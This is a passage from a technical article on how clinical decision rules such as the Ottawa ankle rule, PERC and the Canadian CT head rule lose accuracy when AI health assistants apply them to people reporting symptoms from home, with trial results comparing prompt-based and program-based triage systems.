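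Prevalence also can't explain why the San Francisco Syncope Rule, which flags people who have fainted and are at risk of a serious outcome, was less sensitive in a later study. According to JournalFeed, an early validation in 791 patients found a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 56%. When other researchers tested the rule in *Failure to validate the San Francisco Syncope Rule* (2008), it missed 16 of 61 serious outcomes, a sensitivity of 74%. Specificity was almost unchanged at 57%, and serious outcomes were only slightly more common, at 9% instead of 7%.

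With the new prevalence and the old sensitivity, the residual-risk formula would have predicted a serious outcome in about 0.3% of cleared patients. The actual figure was about 4%. Thiruganasambandamoorthy and colleagues found inconsistent definitions of an abnormal heart tracing, which is one reason a syncope rule can lose accuracy in a new hospital.

People who ask a chatbot about fainting probably differ even more from the patients in these studies, because many people who faint see no doctor. *Incidence and outcome of first syncope in primary care* cites rates of 9.3 general practice visits per 1,000 people a year for fainting, and only 0.7 emergency department visits.

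### Time since the injury or first symptom

One item in the CT head rule is whether the patient is less than fully alert two hours after the injury. The 74-year-old in the Swiss study reached hospital half an hour after a fall, and staff found her fully alert. A scan 20 minutes later showed bleeding, and half an hour after that she was confused and did not recognise her son. She had surgery and recovered. Uccella and colleagues point out that staff had scored her alertness before the two-hour point used in the rule.

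Even two hours is sometimes too soon to tell. *Validation of the sensitivity of the National Emergency X-Radiography Utilization Study (NEXUS)* checked the CT head rule's high-risk items against patients who needed brain surgery. The items caught 98.7% of them and missed three, two of whom had bleeding just inside the skull and had stayed alert for a long time before getting worse.

Someone who messages an assistant 20 minutes after hitting their head cannot have a negative result yet. Repeated vomiting is already a warning sign, but not having vomited so far doesn't rule out a serious injury. The assistant can advise them on what to watch for, but it shouldn't present an early negative as the rule's result.

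Many studies also exclude people whose symptoms began too long ago. The Ottawa ankle study excluded injuries more than ten days old, and the Dutch leg-clot study accepted symptoms lasting up to 30 days. If an ankle still hurts after three weeks, the person needs a different assessment. A negative result also covers only a limited period. The San Francisco rule predicts serious outcomes over about a week, so it does not show whether someone who fainted needs heart tests next month.

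### Who examines the person

Some items in a rule depend on a clinician's judgement rather than observation alone. Suppose a person's calf is swollen by more than 3 cm and pressing on it leaves a dent. That gives two points on the Wells score, above the cut-off of 1. If the doctor thinks a torn muscle is just as likely as a clot, the score drops to zero and the person counts as low-risk. An assistant that subtracts those two points replaces the opinion of someone who has examined the leg with a guess based on a few messages.

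PERC requires a similar judgement before its first item, because it is only for patients a doctor already considers unlikely to have a clot. Geersing, Takada and colleagues replaced the doctor's impression with a score of 4 or less on a separate Wells score for clots in the lung. Among patients who came without a referral, 1.1% of those cleared had a clot, compared with 0.9% when doctors used their own impression. Software could add up that score, but one item still requires someone to judge whether a clot is the most likely diagnosis.

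Other items need equipment, such as the heart tracing and blood test in the San Francisco rule. Someone can add up the Wells score for the leg without a D-dimer blood test, but in the analysis of 10,002 patients, even the lowest possible score, −2, left about a 5% chance of a clot without one. Skipping the test at that risk would be acceptable only if a missed clot were less than 19 times as bad as an unneeded test. An assistant can use the score to explain why someone needs a blood test, but not to tell them to skip it.

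A person's answers about their medical history depend on the care they have had. *A Narrative Review of Syncope Decision Rules* warns that people without health insurance may have undiagnosed heart disease. So "no history of heart failure" is less reassuring from someone who hasn't seen a doctor in ten years.

Researchers do not assume that a rule works for a new kind of examiner, even a trained one. *Head Injury Evaluation and Ambulance Diagnosis (HOME) Study protocol* describes a feasibility study in Greater Manchester of whether paramedics can use the CT head rule. One of its aims is to measure how often paramedics and emergency doctors agree on the findings. An untrained person at home differs from the original examiners much more than a paramedic does.

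### What question the rule answers

A rule can pass every other check and still not fit the question the person asked. ABCD2 estimates the risk of a full stroke after a suspected transient ischaemic attack (TIA), or mini-stroke, whose symptoms go away by themselves. It adds up points for age, blood pressure, symptom type and duration, and diabetes. A low score can seem like a natural reason to wait.

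NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises against using scores such as ABCD2 to assess the risk of a later stroke or to decide how urgently to refer someone with a suspected TIA. It recommends that a specialist see everyone with a suspected TIA within 24 hours of the start of symptoms.

*Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, which sets out the correct level of care for 39 test cases, includes one that shows how the ABCD2 score can mislead. A 45-year-old has had two episodes of numbness in the left arm in a week, each lasting about 15 minutes, and now feels fine. The score is only about 1 out of 7, but the document cites an average stroke risk of about 4% in the first 24 hours after a TIA. An assistant relying on the score could easily conclude, wrongly, that a routine appointment is enough.

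The document accepts either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, though the later end of that range is hard to reconcile with NICE's 24-hour limit. The document also notes that a consumer assistant cannot confirm that a specialist clinic has space, and recommends the emergency department when nobody can confirm a same-day assessment. A form of blanket escalation is therefore correct for a suspected TIA, because everyone needs urgent assessment whatever their score.

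### "No scan needed" and "no care needed"

Most rules help a doctor decide whether to scan someone already in hospital, so a negative result is only a partial guide to whether a person can stay at home.

| Rule | What a negative result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa ankle | A significant ankle fracture | A broken heel, a break near the knee, a torn tendon |
| Canadian CT head | An important brain injury | A neck injury, concussion |
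| PERC | A clot in the lung | A heart attack, pneumonia, a collapsed lung |

GPnotebook warns that a person with a twisted ankle needs separate X-rays if they have tenderness over the heel bone or the upper end of the fibula (just below the knee). They could have none of the ankle rule's findings and still have a fracture in one of those places. An assistant that asks only the rule's questions would miss the pain below the knee.

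The problem is worse when hospital staff dealt with the most obvious emergencies before anyone applied the rule. The study behind the CT head rule excluded patients with a new neurological problem affecting a particular part of the body, such as a weak arm. Those patients clearly needed a doctor, so the rule has no item for arm weakness. A 30-year-old with a weak arm after a fall could therefore answer "no" to every item. Developers have to add questions about such exclusions and treat some of them as red flags, meaning findings that alone justify urgent care.

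A negative result on a rule for one condition may not change whether a person needs emergency care. Suppose a person with chest pain has a 2% chance of a clot in the lung, a 4% chance of a heart attack and a 1% chance of some other emergency. If these do not overlap, the total is 7%. A negative result on a rule for clots with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity lowers the chance of a clot to about 0.3%. The total is still at least 5.3%, because the other two risks have not gone down. If the threshold for emergency care is 2%, the person should still get emergency care.

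A few extra questions may be enough to deal with what the rule leaves open about an uncomplicated ankle injury. But with chest pain, the risk of a heart attack would be enough to send this person to hospital, however they answered questions about clots.

### What a positive result means

PERC can only rule out a clot, not confirm one. If none of its eight items is present and a doctor already thinks a clot is unlikely, the patient can avoid further tests. If any item is present, doctors cannot use PERC to rule out a clot, according to *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*. *Recent advances in understanding, diagnosing and treating venous thrombosis* goes further, stating that these patients require a D-dimer test or imaging.

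The two descriptions agree if a doctor already suspects a clot enough to order a test. A negative PERC result then lets the doctor cancel the test, and a positive one leaves the plan unchanged. The descriptions lead to very different advice if an assistant runs PERC on everyone who mentions chest pain. Being 50 or older is enough for a positive result, so the assistant would recommend tests to every one of these users in that age group.

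A positive PERC result is weak evidence of a clot. Among patients who came to the emergency department on their own, 7% had a clot. PERC flagged 79% of all these patients, and about 8.5% of those it flagged had a clot. For someone who starts with a 1% chance, a positive result raises it to about 1.2%.

That is still too low to justify testing. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, the protocol for the PROPER trial of PERC, cites a threshold of 1.8%, calculated with Pauker and Kassirer's method. Below that threshold, a D-dimer test does more harm than good on average, because a positive result leads to a CT scan, which has its own risks. An assistant that treated the positive PERC result as a reason to act would therefore send the person for tests they were better off without.

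After a positive result from a one-way rule, the assistant should give the advice it would have given if the rule did not exist. A single item on the rule may still matter by itself. Among PERC's items, for example, coughing up blood deserves attention whatever the overall result, but being 50 does not.

### When users are less ill than hospital patients

People who ask an assistant from home are probably less ill on average than emergency patients, so a negative result is safer for them but a positive result is less useful. If 1% of users have the condition, the rule in the first table flags 75% of all users, and about 99 in 100 of those flagged don't have it. The more likely error is therefore unneeded care.

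However, milder illness is often harder to detect. In the PERC data, the rule missed 4.3% of clots in patients who had come on their own, compared with 2.4% in those whom doctors had referred. But prevalence was lower in the patients who had come on their own, and it fell much more than sensitivity did, so those the rule cleared still had a lower risk of a clot.

A low residual risk, meaning the risk left after a negative result, doesn't show that the rule works if most users are healthy. If 1% of users have the condition and the rule clears 25% of those without it, a drop in sensitivity from 96% to 70% would still leave a residual risk of only 1.2%. This is higher than the 1% risk the person started with, so the rule would be worse than useless. A developer should check that the risk after a negative result is lower than the risk before any questions were asked.

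Minor head injuries are a good example of unneeded care. The Canadian CT Head Rule is for people who lost consciousness, became disoriented or have amnesia. A 70-year-old who bumps their head on a cupboard and has none of these is outside its scope, but applying it anyway would flag them because of their age. According to *Application of the Canadian Computed Tomography Head Rule* (2018), no evidence existed on whom to scan after such minimal injuries. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study of 240 people with minimal injuries, but a clinician had already decided that each of them needed a scan, so they were probably more worrying cases than most people who bump their head.

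Some users are as ill as patients who seek care in person, but avoid hospital because of the cost. Others ask on behalf of a sick relative. Geersing, Takada and colleagues found the highest failure rates in hospital inpatients and nursing home residents, 24% of whom had a clot. Even strategies that included a blood test missed clots in 1.7% to 5.1% of the people they cleared. A daughter asking about her father in a nursing home may write the same message as a healthy 30-year-old with the same symptoms, so the assistant has to find out who the patient is and where they live.

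### When no rule fits

If someone is outside a rule's scope, the assistant cannot use the rule to lower its estimate of their risk, but this doesn't show that they need urgent care. The assistant should not ignore the exclusion, or change the cut-off without data.

Sometimes there is another rule for the person's group. Park, Barbieri and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-centric study for development and validation of a CT head rule*, developed one for people with mild head injuries who take direct oral anticoagulants, a newer type of blood thinner. The Dutch researchers developed their own rule for leg clots in primary care. In *Excluding deep vein thrombosis safely in primary care* (2006), that rule classified 112 patients as very low risk, and none of them had a clot. In so small a group, the true rate of clots could still be as high as 2.7%. A rule for a specific group needs the same evidence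 as any other rule, but often has less.

If no rule is suitable, a guideline may cover the person directly. Uccella and colleagues report that NICE recommends a head scan for people on anticoagulants or antiplatelet drugs, other than aspirin alone, who lost consciousness or have amnesia after a head injury. If people on these drugs have neither symptom, NICE recommends that they and their doctor decide together whether to scan. A telephone triage protocol is another option, although the sensitivity of its questions has not been measured.

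Otherwise the assistant has to compare the pre-test probability for people like this one with the threshold. If the probability is already below the threshold, home care can be the right advice without any rule. If it is above, or if nobody has a reasonable estimate and a missed diagnosis could be fatal, the assistant should refer. Red flags still count in either case. Repeated vomiting after a head injury is at least as worrying in someone who takes a blood thinner, although the absence of vomiting is no longer reassuring.

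## Getting reliable findings from a person at home

Even when a rule covers the person asking, the assistant has to find out whether they have any of the findings the rule lists. At home, the person has to do the exam, often while in pain, and describe the result in a chat.

### Fifty patients who examined their own ankles

*Can patients apply the Ottawa ankle rules to themselves?* (Blackham, Claridge and Benger, 2008) studied 50 people aged 16 to 63 who had come to an emergency department in Bristol, England, within 48 hours of an ankle injury. Each person received an information sheet and a questionnaire with pictures, examined their own ankle and wrote down the results. A clinician who did not know their results then examined the same ankle.

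All 50 patients identified at least one of the rule's findings, so they all concluded that they needed an X-ray. The clinicians identified at least one finding in 45 of the patients. Seven patients had a fracture.

| | Patients' own findings | Clinicians' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures flagged | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| People without a fracture cleared | 0 of 43 | 5 of 43 |
| Specificity | 0% | 12% |

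The clinicians' column is based on the assumption that none of the five people they cleared had a fracture. Only one of the five had an X-ray. Of the other four, three did not return to the hospital within a month, and one had a ruptured Achilles tendon, which the rule does not cover.

Patients and clinicians reached the same final result in 45 of the 50 cases (90%). But when one side flags everybody and the other flags 90%, chance alone produces 90% agreement. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore zero.

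Agreement was worst on walking. Patients and clinicians gave the same answer in only 17 of 50 cases, or 34%. One side answered "yes" for 21 people and the other for 24, so by chance they would have agreed in 0.42 × 0.48 + 0.58 × 0.52 of cases, or about 50%. That gives

κ = (0.34 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = −0.32

A kappa this far below zero means that patients and clinicians tended to give opposite answers, so they may have understood the question differently. If patients had only found walking hard to judge, their answers would have been close to random and kappa close to zero. The question covers two moments, straight after the injury and in the emergency department, and someone who could walk at only one of them might answer either way. The researchers also offered everyone painkillers, which may have helped some people walk by the time the clinician saw them.

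Patients did better at finding tender bone. Kappa was 0.71 for the navicular, 0.56 for the outer ankle, 0.45 for the inner ankle and 0.24 for the base of the fifth metatarsal. Only the kappa for the navicular would have met the minimum of 0.6 that the Ottawa researchers set for agreement between doctors.

Blackham and colleagues concluded that publicising the rule was unlikely to reduce demand for care and might increase it. The study is too small to establish this. With seven fractures, the true sensitivity of self-examination could be as low as 65%. The difference between 50 and 45 positive results is also less certain than the reported *p* of 0.02 suggests, because that figure comes from a test for two separate groups, whereas the study rated the same people twice. A test for paired ratings gives about 0.06.

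The patients were also unlike most people who would ask an assistant. They had already decided to come to hospital. They knew that clinicians use the rule to decide who gets an X-ray, so anyone who wanted one had a reason to report a finding. The clinicians cleared only 12% of the people without a fracture, compared with 40% in the original Ottawa study. Even perfect self-examination would have spared only five people an X-ray.

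### How wrong answers change a rule's result

The Ottawa rule flags anyone with at least one of its findings, so each extra question adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose someone has none of five findings but has a 15% chance of wrongly reporting each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of five correct answers is 0.85⁵, or 44%, so the rule flags 56% of the people it should clear.

Under-reporting is more dangerous, and it doesn't show up in the overall Bristol result. For every tender spot on the questionnaire, some patients did not report tenderness that the clinician found. All of them reported something else, so the rule still flagged them.

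In the made-up group of 1,000 people with injured ankles, the rule clears 343 people when a clinician examines everyone, and three of them have a fracture. Now suppose that people examine themselves at home. Of the people in whom a clinician would find nothing, half report a finding. Of the people in whom a clinician would find something, 5% report none. The rule then clears about 204 people, nine of whom have a fracture.

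The residual risk has risen from 0.9% to 4.3%, so the rule is worth using only if a missed fracture is less than 22 times as bad as an unneeded X-ray, down from 113 times. This example assumes that people with a fracture overlook their findings as often as everyone else, which is probably too pessimistic, since a broken ankle usually hurts more. But it shows that self-report can make a rule both less useful and less safe.

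### What parents can report about a sick child

Researchers have also tested questionnaires that parents fill in. SORT for Kids was a website to help parents decide whether a child with flu-like illness needed emergency care. It came out of a 2009 flu pandemic project whose designers added expert advice to a validated decision rule, according to *Web-based self-triage of influenza-like illness during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic* (2010).

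*Feasibility of web-based self-triage by parents of children with influenza-like illness* (2012) reports a test of a self-triage website with 294 parents and other caregivers at two US children's emergency departments. The site gave them no advice, so that it could not influence the children's care. It flagged 14 of the 15 children who needed emergency treatment at that visit, a sensitivity of 93.3%, though with so few cases the true figure could be as low as 68%. It also flagged 236 of the 271 children who did not need to be there, so its specificity was about 13%.

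Nine in ten caregivers called the site "very easy" to understand and use, yet it still raised false alarms, so ease of use is a poor guide to whether a tool can tell sick children from well ones. Unlike in Bristol, clinicians did not answer the same questions, so the false alarms may have come from the caregivers' answers, the questions or both.

A Dutch app called *Should I See a Doctor?* looks better, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 74%, but these figures compare its advice with a telephone nurse's, not with what happened to the patients. They come from only 126 of its 4,456 users, most of whom were not asking about a child. The app advised less urgent care than the nurse in 11% of cases, none of which seemed life-threatening. By early 2019, researchers had published studies of only three digital tools, including these two, to help parents decide whether a sick child needed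 care, and none had shown a fall in urgent care use.

A simpler approach is to ask parents how worried they are. Pöyry, Turunen and colleagues (2026), in *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children*, asked the parents of 2,375 children at a Finnish emergency department 36 questions before a doctor saw the child. About 24% of the children had a severe illness, defined by the care they needed, such as a hospital stay of more than 24 hours. Moderate or high parental worry detected severe illness with a sensitivity of 91.0% and a specificity of 17.5%.

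University of Oulu's *A parent's concern is a warning sign* (2026) quotes Pöyry as saying that parents recognise serious illness very well when asked whether they are worried, even if they cannot describe the symptoms accurately. But a parent's lack of worry lowers the chance of severe illness only from 24% to about 14%. The negative likelihood ratio, the number by which a negative result multiplies the odds, is about 0.5 for both parental worry and SORT for Kids, compared with 0.08 for the Ottawa ankle rule when clinicians use it.

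More detailed questions added little. Severe illness was more likely if a parent said the child was paying them less attention than usual, but parents reported this for only 18% of the severely ill children. A machine-learning model that used all the answers predicted hospital admission moderately well, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For feverish children under two, it scored only 0.61.

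Parents also left some questions blank. Nearly all answered the question about worry, but only 68% said whether the child was "exceptionally ill". An assistant should therefore accept "not sure" as an answer and record the finding as missing rather than absent.

All these parents had already brought their child to hospital. The least worried parents stay at home, so worry might be a more specific sign of illness there than it appears to be in hospital. An assistant can reasonably treat a parent's strong worry as a reason to look further into a child's illness, but it should not treat calm as evidence that the child is well.

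### What people leave out when they talk to a chatbot

People filling in a questionnaire are at least asked every question, but in an ordinary conversation they decide what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this in the UK experiment that Lin describes. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

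| | Relevant condition identified | Right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used a model, and was better at identifying a relevant condition. The second column matters more for triage. The models were right only 56% of the time even when given every detail, so incomplete information explains only part of their poor performance.

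To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. One person held back details on purpose to test the model's suggestions.

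Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the same bleed around the brain in similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes a message from a user whom GPT-4o advised to rest this way. The user mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, but not that the headache came on suddenly, a well-known warning sign that the model could have asked about.

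People also misread the replies. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, yet fewer than 35% of the final answers included one. People therefore left out a relevant condition the model had mentioned more often than the model failed to mention one. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, only a third of them correct, and people were poor at choosing among them. An assistant that gives one clear recommendation may prevent some of these errors.

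A German trial also suggests that the form of the answer matters. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, 2025) showed 600 people a case and then advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom app with structured questions. Ada's advice raised the share of people who chose the right level of care from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT's advice left it at about 54%. The researchers entered the symptoms, so the trial shows how people use advice but not whether they can supply the findings themselves.

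People may also pass on someone else's opinion along with their symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health in which some messages said that family or friends had played the symptoms down. In borderline cases, these comments made the advice much more likely to change, usually toward less urgent care. A comment like "My husband thinks it's nothing" is not a finding that a decision rule uses, so an assistant should not let it affect the rule's result.

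### Trials with newer models

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024 using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old models. Its participants were also acting out an illness they did not have. Later trials have used people's own health questions and assistants that ask for more information.

The largest study, *SymptomAI* (2026), randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five AI agents. Agents that carried out a full symptom interview before suggesting a diagnosis were more accurate than one that let the user lead. The agents' diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. However, only 1,228 participants later reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and they may have differed from the rest.

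*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults. Clinicians rated conversations with a structured agent as more comprehensive than those with a lightly prompted chatbot, and about as safe. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a smaller trial of 130 people preferred an assistant that asked for context, though the trial did not measure accuracy.

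Together these trials are good evidence for structured questions, but none measured whether people ended up at the right level of care. A better diagnosis should often lead to better triage, but the assistant also needs to judge urgency correctly.

Checking against a fixed list of the findings a rule needs is a safer way for an assistant to judge whether it has asked enough than relying on its own confidence. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), which involved real primary care patients, the model's confidence rose as conversations went on but was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right.

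### Which findings survive self-report

The table ranks common findings from most to least reliable when an untrained person reports them. Only the rows on tenderness and function are based on measured agreement with clinicians. The others are judgements based on what the person has to know or do to answer.

| Finding | Reliability | Likely error | Better question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | High | The user gives their own age when asking about a relative | "How old is the person with the symptoms?" |
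| Medicines | Fairly high with the packet in hand | They don't know that a tablet is a blood thinner | "Please copy the names from the packets" |
| Timing | Fairly high for an injury, lower for gradual symptoms | "Yesterday" could mean 6 or 36 hours ago | "What time did it happen?" |
| Tenderness at a named place | Mixed (kappa 0.24 to 0.71) | They press the wrong place, or soft tissue instead of bone | A picture of exactly where to press |
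| Function | Mixed to poor (kappa −0.32 for walking, 0.43 for frailty) | They combine different times or judge by how they feel | "Can you take four steps now, even with a limp?" |
| Pulse, blood oxygen and blood pressure | Poor without a device | They guess from symptoms | "What number does the device show?" |
| Alertness | Very poor from the patient | A confused person may not know they are confused | Ask someone who is with them |

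The frailty figure comes from *Feasibility of preoperative patient self-assessed frailty*, in which 73 people awaiting surgery and their clinicians rated the patients' frailty on the same nine-point scale. Their scores matched in 41% of cases and differed by two points or more in 23%. When the scores differed, patients rated themselves as frailer than their clinicians did 70% of the time. Despite this average tendency to over-report, self-assessment can miss frail individuals. Three of the six people whom clinicians considered frail said they were not.

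The ranking also depends on how close a person's finding is to a rule's cut-off. A rough idea of timing is enough to tell that an ankle injury is less than ten days old, but not that two hours have passed since a head injury. PERC, the list for ruling out a clot in the lung, requires a pulse below 100. Someone with a pulse near 100 who counts beats for 15 seconds and multiplies by four can get the wrong result by missing one beat.

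### Ways to get better findings

**Guided self-examination** is the cheapest remedy, but the Bristol study's results were discouraging even though patients had pictures and written instructions. An assistant could still improve on the questionnaire by asking separately about walking straight after the injury and walking now, and letting software combine the answers. It could also wait until the person has answered before explaining which answers lead to an X-ray. Both changes are sensible, but the Bristol study did not try them, so a developer would have to test whether they help.

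**Photographs** work only for findings a camera can show. Sayres and colleagues cite evidence that tools using phone photos can help people name a skin condition, although people tend to fixate on the app's example images. They also cite a skin-cancer app whose use was associated with more insurance claims for skin malignancies, which could reflect better detection, overdiagnosis or both. A photo of an ankle cannot show tenderness, and the swelling and bruising it does show are not in the Ottawa rule. A short video of the person taking four steps would be more useful.

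**Home devices** let people measure a value instead of guessing it. But the studies that validated PERC used measurements taken in hospital, so they don't show whether home readings are accurate enough. If a fingertip sensor reads two percentage points too high, someone with a blood oxygen level of 93% appears to have 95% and passes an item they should fail. A developer could require a repeat reading and count any result near the cut-off as abnormal.

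**A nurse or other clinician** could check the one finding the assistant cannot get. Blackham and colleagues cite evidence that emergency nurse practitioners apply the Ottawa rule reliably, so someone whose only uncertain finding is bone tenderness could see a nurse at a minor injury clinic instead of going to an emergency department. A clinician could not check tenderness by phone, but could help assess alertness or whether a symptom fits the rule's definition. The NHS 111 studies support this only indirectly, because their clinicians reassessed the whole call. In Anderson and Roland's study, the GPs' time cost about £28 per case, so calling a clinician about every user would be expensive.

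Whichever method a developer chooses, the rule needs to be validated again with findings from the people who will supply them. *Evaluation of the accuracy, safety, utility and feasibility*, a study protocol, describes one such test, in which emergency patients complete an urgency questionnaire themselves and experts judge whether its advice was appropriate. In a test of an ankle rule, users would report their findings before a clinician examined their ankles, and everyone would have an X-ray. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, the study would need 60 fractures with no misses. At a fracture rate of 15%, that would take about 400 people, eight times as many as in Bristol.

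## Applying the rule with a language model or a separate program

An assistant can turn a person's findings into a result in several ways. In the simplest design, *free judgement*, a language model reads the conversation and recommends care based on its training. With the *rule in the prompt*, the developer adds the rule's text to the model's instructions and the model applies it. With a *separate program*, the model only turns the person's words into findings, such as "outer ankle bone tender: yes", and ordinary code applies the rule to them.

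### Better prompts without a rule

Developers who rely on free judgement usually try to improve it by changing the instructions. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, gave ten OpenAI models 45 real cases and asked whether each called for emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. With a plain prompt, the models recommended self-care in only 13.4% of the cases where it was right. This rose to 29.8% when they were prompted to match the case to a familiar situation and then imagine whether the chosen action would work, as experienced people do when deciding under uncertainty. Overall accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.6%.

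Even with the better prompt, the models advised seeing a professional in about 70% of the cases that needed only self-care. The cases included only two emergencies, far too few to show whether this prompt made the models miss more of them.

### ALLMTS and the nurse guidelines

ALLMTS, the system that Janiszewski and colleagues built, uses a separate program to apply the 314 Schmitt-Thompson guidelines for telephone nurses. It works from an intake note like those nurses write during calls, typically about 80 words long.

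1. The model extracts the person's age, sex and reasons for calling, using only what the note states.
2. Software narrows the guidelines to the 50 whose titles are closest in meaning to the note.
3. The model picks one of the 50. It prefers the more specific guideline, but a life-threatening condition takes priority.
4. The model answers every question in that guideline "true" or "false". Some questions have several parts joined by "and" or "or", and some have exceptions, which the program combines into one answer.
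5. The program goes through the answers from the most urgent level of care down and takes the first "true". If that question links to a more suitable guideline, the system switches to it and repeats step 4.
6. If no answer is "true", the program gives no recommendation.

In one of the notes, a 59-year-old woman's left arm suddenly went weak and recovered within five minutes. The correct answer is to go to the emergency department now, even though she feels fine.

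The table shows the results for 566 such notes. All four versions used GPT-5.2.

| | Correct level of care | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free judgement | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Free judgement with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Guideline in the prompt | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |

In the "guideline in the prompt" version, the system chose a guideline as usual, but the model then read all of it and picked the level of care itself. This version gained 43 percentage points over free judgement, compared with 48 for ALLMTS. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model the right guideline. Making it answer each question and leaving the final step to a program added the other five points.

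Asking the bare model several times and taking the most common answer would not have helped much. Janiszewski and colleagues ran 50 of the notes ten times each, scoring only five broad levels of urgency. The bare model's free judgement was wrong on all ten runs for 12 notes. ALLMTS was right on all ten runs for 47 notes, and there was no note it got wrong every time.

The 95% measures how faithfully ALLMTS follows the guidelines, not patient safety. The guidelines' publisher wrote each note to test one question in one guideline and included enough detail to answer it. An answer counted as correct if it matched the level of care that the guideline attaches to that question. If the guideline is wrong for some patients, a system that follows it perfectly will still score 100%. Five expert nurses chose the correct level for 94.4% of the 50 notes, compared with 98% for ALLMTS, but this also measures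 how closely each followed the guidelines.

ALLMTS did much worse on cases that other researchers had written, with an accuracy of 41% on one set and 58% on another. Clinical experts judged that these cases lacked details needed to apply the guidelines. A nurse would have asked the caller for them, but ALLMTS cannot ask questions, and it treats anything missing from the note as absent.

### TRACE and messages from families in India

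The non-profit Noora Health supports families in India, mostly mothers and newborns, after they leave hospital. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp and have to spot the emergencies among them. In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) describe TRACE, a system that flags likely emergencies for the nurses but does not reply to patients.

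The earlier system gave a model a list of danger signs and let it judge each message. In TRACE, a model translates the message into English and extracts symptoms from a fixed vocabulary, which maps 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms. It also extracts context, such as the stage of pregnancy. A program then applies rules written by Noora's clinicians, originally 231 of them. Burning urination during pregnancy, for example, is an emergency only with fever, and reduced movement of the baby is an emergency only after the first trimester.

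Jagga and colleagues compared the designs on 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies. Recall is another name for sensitivity. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

| | Recall | Emergencies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of danger signs in the prompt | 0.565 | 83 of 147 | 44 of 280 |
| Clinicians' rules in the prompt | 0.837 | 123 of 147 | 87 of 280 |
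| TRACE (separate program) | 0.810 | 119 of 147 | 73 of 280 |

Most of the gain came from writing the rules down. Noora's clinicians had been following an undocumented decision tree that they had learned through training and experience. With the tree in its prompt, the model identified 40 more emergencies but also raised 43 more false alarms.

Putting the rules in a separate program instead of the prompt led to four more missed emergencies and 14 fewer false alarms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, the prompt is the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Jagga and colleagues chose the program because clinicians can see which step went wrong and correct it. The program costs about 1.5 times as much to run as the prompt, but still less than a tenth of a US cent per message.

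The labels used as correct answers were uncertain. Two clinicians labelled every message and agreed on 83% of them (kappa 0.63). When they disagreed, the senior clinician's label counted.

TRACE went live in June 2026 and has since processed 152,421 messages, flagging 28,535 of them (18.7%). Nurses marked 17.8% of the flagged messages as over-escalations, whereas 38% of the flags in the test were false alarms. The live rate may be lower because live messages are easier to classify or because busy nurses leave some wrong flags uncorrected. Jagga and colleagues treat the nurses' corrections as a noisy measure.

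Nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before, but their reports do not establish how many were missed. If TRACE flags 81% of emergencies in live use, as it did in the test, and the nurses' corrections are accurate, it has left about 5,500 unflagged. Nurses also handle the unflagged messages and may have recognised many of these emergencies. When a chatbot answers people directly, no nurse is there to recognise the emergencies it misses.

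Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch without changing the prompt. A new rule that can only raise a flag cannot make the program miss an emergency it used to catch, but it can add false alarms. Developers can check for false alarms by running the new rules on stored findings, without using the model again.

### Tests on derived rules

ALLMTS and TRACE both apply consensus protocols. Tests on derived decision rules have mostly used doctors' notes, and their results are less consistent.

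Xiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) turned 15 published rules for injuries into code in *CDR-Agent*. Their system selects the rules that fit a note, has GPT-4o extract the findings and runs the code. They compared it with GPT-4o given the same note and all the rules in its prompt.

| | Rules in the prompt | Separate program |
|---|---|---|
| 400 complete notes: sensitivity | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 400 complete notes: specificity | 70.8% | 68.7% |
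| 144 real notes: sensitivity | 93.6% | 68.3% |
| 144 real notes: specificity | 65.2% | 98.3% |

The program was much more sensitive on complete notes, generated from study records with no missing values, than on real notes, which often omit findings. The code counted every missing finding as absent, so it recommended fewer scans on the real notes.

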